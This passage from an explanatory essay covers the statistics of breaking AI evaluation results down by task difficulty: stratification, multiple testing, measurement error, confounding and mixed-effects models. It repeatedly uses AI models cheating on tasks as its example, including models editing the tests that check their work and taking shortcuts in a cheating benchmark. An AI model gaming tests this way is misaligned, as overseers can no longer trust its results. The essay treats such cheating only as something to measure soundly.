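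Fitting a curve requires an assumption about its shape, such as METR's straight line. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to all the models together, and it predicted results better than the straight line. METR had earlier fitted a separate flexible curve to each model, which did not improve on the line's predictions.

Nguyen and Fithian's curve still assumes that success never rises as tasks get longer. This assumption is reasonable for success but might not be for misbehaviour. A model might cheat most on tasks of medium difficulty if it solves the easy ones honestly and can't find the shortcut in the hard ones. A curve that can only rise or only fall could not show this peak.

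Averaging results within difficulty strata requires no assumption about the shape of the relationship between difficulty and performance, but it hides differences between tasks in the same stratum. If a stratum covers tasks from 1 to 8 hours long, its average can't show a change in performance at 3 hours. Plotting the stratum averages with the fitted curve lets readers check one against the other.

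Evaluators can also easily distort results through their choice of strata, even by accident. Suppose an evaluator ranks 40 tasks by difficulty, and the model misbehaves on the 3rd, 8th, 14th, 19th, 22nd, 24th, 33rd and 38th. The misbehaviour rate is 20% in each half of the list. If the evaluator instead uses three strata and calls tasks 21 to 25 "medium", the rates are 20%, 40% and 13%, and misbehaviour seems to peak at medium difficulty.

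Searching for a single dividing line causes the same problem. If difficulty has no effect and an evaluator tries all four boundaries between five equal strata, at least one split will look significant at the 5% level about 15% of the time. Meng and colleagues' "maximum imitable difficulty" came from a search over every possible threshold, which made a chance result even more likely. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the boundaries before they see any results.

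Testing many difficulty variables also produces false findings. If none of ADeLe's 18 scales was related to cheating, and the 18 tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% threshold is 60%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving about 0.3% here. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a less strict correction that limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It corrects its main tests this way and labels the others exploratory. Such care is rare among benchmark papers. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 of them, in which only 16% reported any statistics.

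### Errors in the difficulty variable

Random errors in the difficulty variable make a real trend look flatter. Suppose a model misbehaves on 10% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and that 20% of the tasks in each stratum belong in the other. The measured rates are then

- easy: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%
- hard: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%

The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 12. For a straight-line trend on a continuous scale, the rule is

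measured slope = true slope × variance of true difficulty / (variance of true difficulty + variance of the errors)

If the errors in measured difficulty vary as much as the true difficulties do, the estimated slope is half the true one. METR's estimates of the noise in its human completion times show that such errors can be large. Adding tasks only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong slope. A weak trend may therefore mean that difficulty matters little or that the evaluator measured it badly.

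Errors in measured difficulty can create a trend if they are linked to the model's behaviour, for instance when evaluators measure difficulty from the tested model's own runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a 20-step task into 80 steps.

Mistakes in detecting misbehaviour can also create a false trend. If an AI judge wrongly flags 2% of short honest runs and 8% of long ones, the hack rate will seem to rise with length even if the model never cheats. Arawjo warns that even when an AI judge agrees closely with people, its scores aren't necessarily safe to analyse directly. He recommends having people label a sample and using their labels to correct the estimates. For a difficulty breakdown, that sample should include runs from every stratum.

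### Length mixed up with other differences

Longer tasks often cover different topics, use more tools and offer more chances to misbehave. Statisticians call this confounding. In the invented example below, some tasks let the model edit the tests that check its work:

| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model can't edit the tests | 4 of 80 (5%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Model can edit the tests | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
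| All | 10 of 100 (10%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |

Misbehaviour is two and a half times as common on long tasks, but length makes no difference among tasks that give the model the same access to the tests. The overall figures are still useful to a company whose long tasks usually have tests the model can edit. They would mislead a developer who tried to reduce cheating by splitting tasks into shorter ones.

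Separating the rows makes each estimate less precise. For a result of 1 out of 20, the confidence interval is about 1% to 24%. Separation also accounts only for differences that the evaluator has recorded. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer work, AI agents found 76.3% of the tasks that take people more than two hours hard, but also 44.4% of those that take less than half an hour. Short tasks were still hard when they required well-timed reactions to what was on the screen, a difficulty that the time people take does not measure.

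In *H2R-Bench*, Rong, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that turn a first-person video of someone handling objects into a video of a robot doing the same thing. They split the results by whether the task needs a tool and by whether it takes two or three actions or at least four. They are unusually careful to call these splits descriptive and not causal, because such properties tend to occur together.

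Rong and colleagues apply the same caution to a comparison between models. Three of the 11 models take the whole source video as input, and the other eight take only still frames. The three score highest, but the models differ in other ways too, so the input may not be the reason. To test this, they gave one of the three, Seedance 2.0, nine frames instead of the video for 24 source clips. On a scale of 0 to 100, its score fell by 27.6 points when the robot was supposed to have a simple gripper and by 41.4 when it was supposed to have a human-like hand. The average gaps between the two groups of models were about 36 points for the gripper and 41 for the hand. The input therefore matters a great deal, though the comparison between models may exaggerate its effect for the gripper.

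### Setting difficulty by design

The Seedance test changed one thing and kept the model and tasks the same. Evaluators can study difficulty in the same way, by making easier and harder versions of a task instead of sorting existing tasks. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) defines a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions a perfect agent would need, so wasted actions don't count, and builds longer versions by adding steps. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) separates the difficulty that comes from how a task's steps depend on one another from the difficulty of giving each tool input in the form it accepts. Comparisons between whole datasets mix the two.

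Designed difficulty can still be confounded if changing it also changes something else. Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi also lengthened the game, and adding rows in BaitBench changed how easy it was to cheat. To test whether length increases cheating, an evaluator could make four versions of each task: short and long, each with and without the same shortcut. If models cheat more on the long version with the shortcut than on the short version with it, neither the topic nor the type of shortcut can explain the increase.

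Matched versions also need fewer tasks, because differences between the original tasks largely cancel out. Gläßer and colleagues calculate that if their two robots shared half of the shelf layouts, the smallest difference in door opening they could reliably detect would fall from 33 to 26 points. Designed tasks are better for finding out why a model misbehaves, but they may be less like real work, so existing tasks are better for estimating how often it misbehaves in practice.

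### A mixed-effects model, term by term

When evaluators have to use existing tasks, a statistical model can account for several recorded differences at once. Gläßer and colleagues used one to check their comparison of two robots, Stretch 3 and Spot, in laboratories in two countries. The robots had to open doors and drawers in IKEA shelves, and a computer program chose each layout at random. The model for one attempt is

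log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + β_R + β_T + β_RT + a_s + b_si

Here p is the chance of success. The left-hand side, called the log-odds, is 0 when p is 50%, about 2 when p is 88% and about −2 when p is 12%. The first four terms are fixed effects, meaning that the model estimates a separate number for each. The values below come from the robots' average success rates and leave out the last two terms:

| Term | Meaning | Value |
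|---|---|---|
| μ | Starting point: Stretch opens a door (18% success) | −1.5 |
| β_R | Change for using Spot | +2.4 |
| β_T | Change for a drawer | +2.1 |
| β_RT | Extra change for Spot with a drawer | −1.0 |
| Total | Spot opens a drawer (88% success) | 2.0 |

β_RT is called an interaction term. Without it, the total would be 3.0 and the predicted success rate would be 95%. β_RT is negative because Spot's advantage is smaller on drawers than on doors. In a difficulty breakdown, the equivalent term shows whether the gap between two AI models changes as tasks get harder.

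The last two terms are random effects. The term a_s raises or lowers the log-odds of success for everything in layout s, because some layouts are awkward. With a_s at −1, Spot's chance of opening a drawer falls from 88% to 73%. The term b_si does the same for one particular door or drawer, such as a drawer near the floor. The model estimates how widely these effects vary across layouts, doors and drawers, so it does not treat ten attempts at one drawer as attempts at ten different drawers.

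Each robot was tested on only six to eight layouts for each kind of task. Spot opened 88% of drawers overall and Stretch 64%, but Spot opened only 65% on one small set of layouts and Stretch opened 71% on another. Even with 568 attempts in total, the 95% interval for Spot's lead on drawers ran from 4 to 45 percentage points. The model also assumes that an awkward layout is equally awkward for both robots, which would be wrong if only one of them could reach the top shelf.

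To study misbehaviour, an evaluator could replace the robots with AI models, add difficulty and its interaction with the AI model, and include terms for the topic and for whether a shortcut is available. The estimated effect of difficulty would then come from comparing tasks that match on topic and shortcut availability. But if every long task has a shortcut and no short one does, the statistical model can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of having a shortcut.

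Mixed models already work on large collections of results. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted one to 29,923 results from 54 AI models on nine benchmarks, separating the effects of the model, the task and the software that runs the model as an agent. NIST applied the method to 22 AI models and found that it often gives narrower intervals than simple averages, provided its assumptions hold.

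### Results for every item

Nobody can check a breakdown or fit such a model from averages alone. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* therefore proposes that evaluators publish each item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score in a standard format. To show that this is practical, its research team built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

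A check for faulty questions found that some in MMLU-Pro barely separated strong models from weak ones, even though experts had reviewed the benchmark. These questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

The team also examined simple deduction problems in the bAbI benchmark. In a typical problem, a model reads that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and must answer what Emily is afraid of. When the team grouped the questions by which models got them right, questions with the same answer mostly fell into the same group. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. Models' scores therefore partly reflected which animals they tended to name. An evaluator who sorted these questions by how many models failed them could end up with a "hard" stratum in which most questions had the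 same answer.

The main objection is that published questions can end up in training data, so that later models have seen the test. The proposal answers that evaluators can hold some questions back, restrict access to verified researchers or delay publication, and that developers can use a standard archive to filter known test questions out of their training data. But the filtering relies on developers choosing to do it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), argues that evaluators have to withhold a large part of a test to reduce the risk substantially, because developers can generate similar questions from the published ones. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, also suggests keeping questions or answers private.

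Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle for safety tests. A list of the harmful requests that a model obeyed would help people misuse the model. ISED suggests different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the model's developer.

Evaluators can reduce both problems by publishing a table of results that leaves out the questions. Each row could give a task's code, difficulty and topic, whether a shortcut was available, and the result of each attempt. Other researchers could then recalculate the intervals, try different strata and fit a mixed model. Someone with access to the full test would still have to check for faulty questions.

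The work involved is the weakest objection to publishing individual responses, because evaluators already have them and only need to convert, check and upload them. Maintaining a shared archive takes continuing work, but common formats reduce it. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a format that records who ran a test, on which model and with what settings, and can also include individual responses.

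### What a report should state

A report that breaks results down by difficulty should state at least:

- how the evaluator measured difficulty, and whether the tested models' own results went into the measure
- the number of tasks in each stratum and the number of attempts at each task
- the rate in each stratum, with a 95% interval and the method for calculating it
- whether the evaluator fixed the strata before seeing the results, and which other difficulty variables and boundaries they tried
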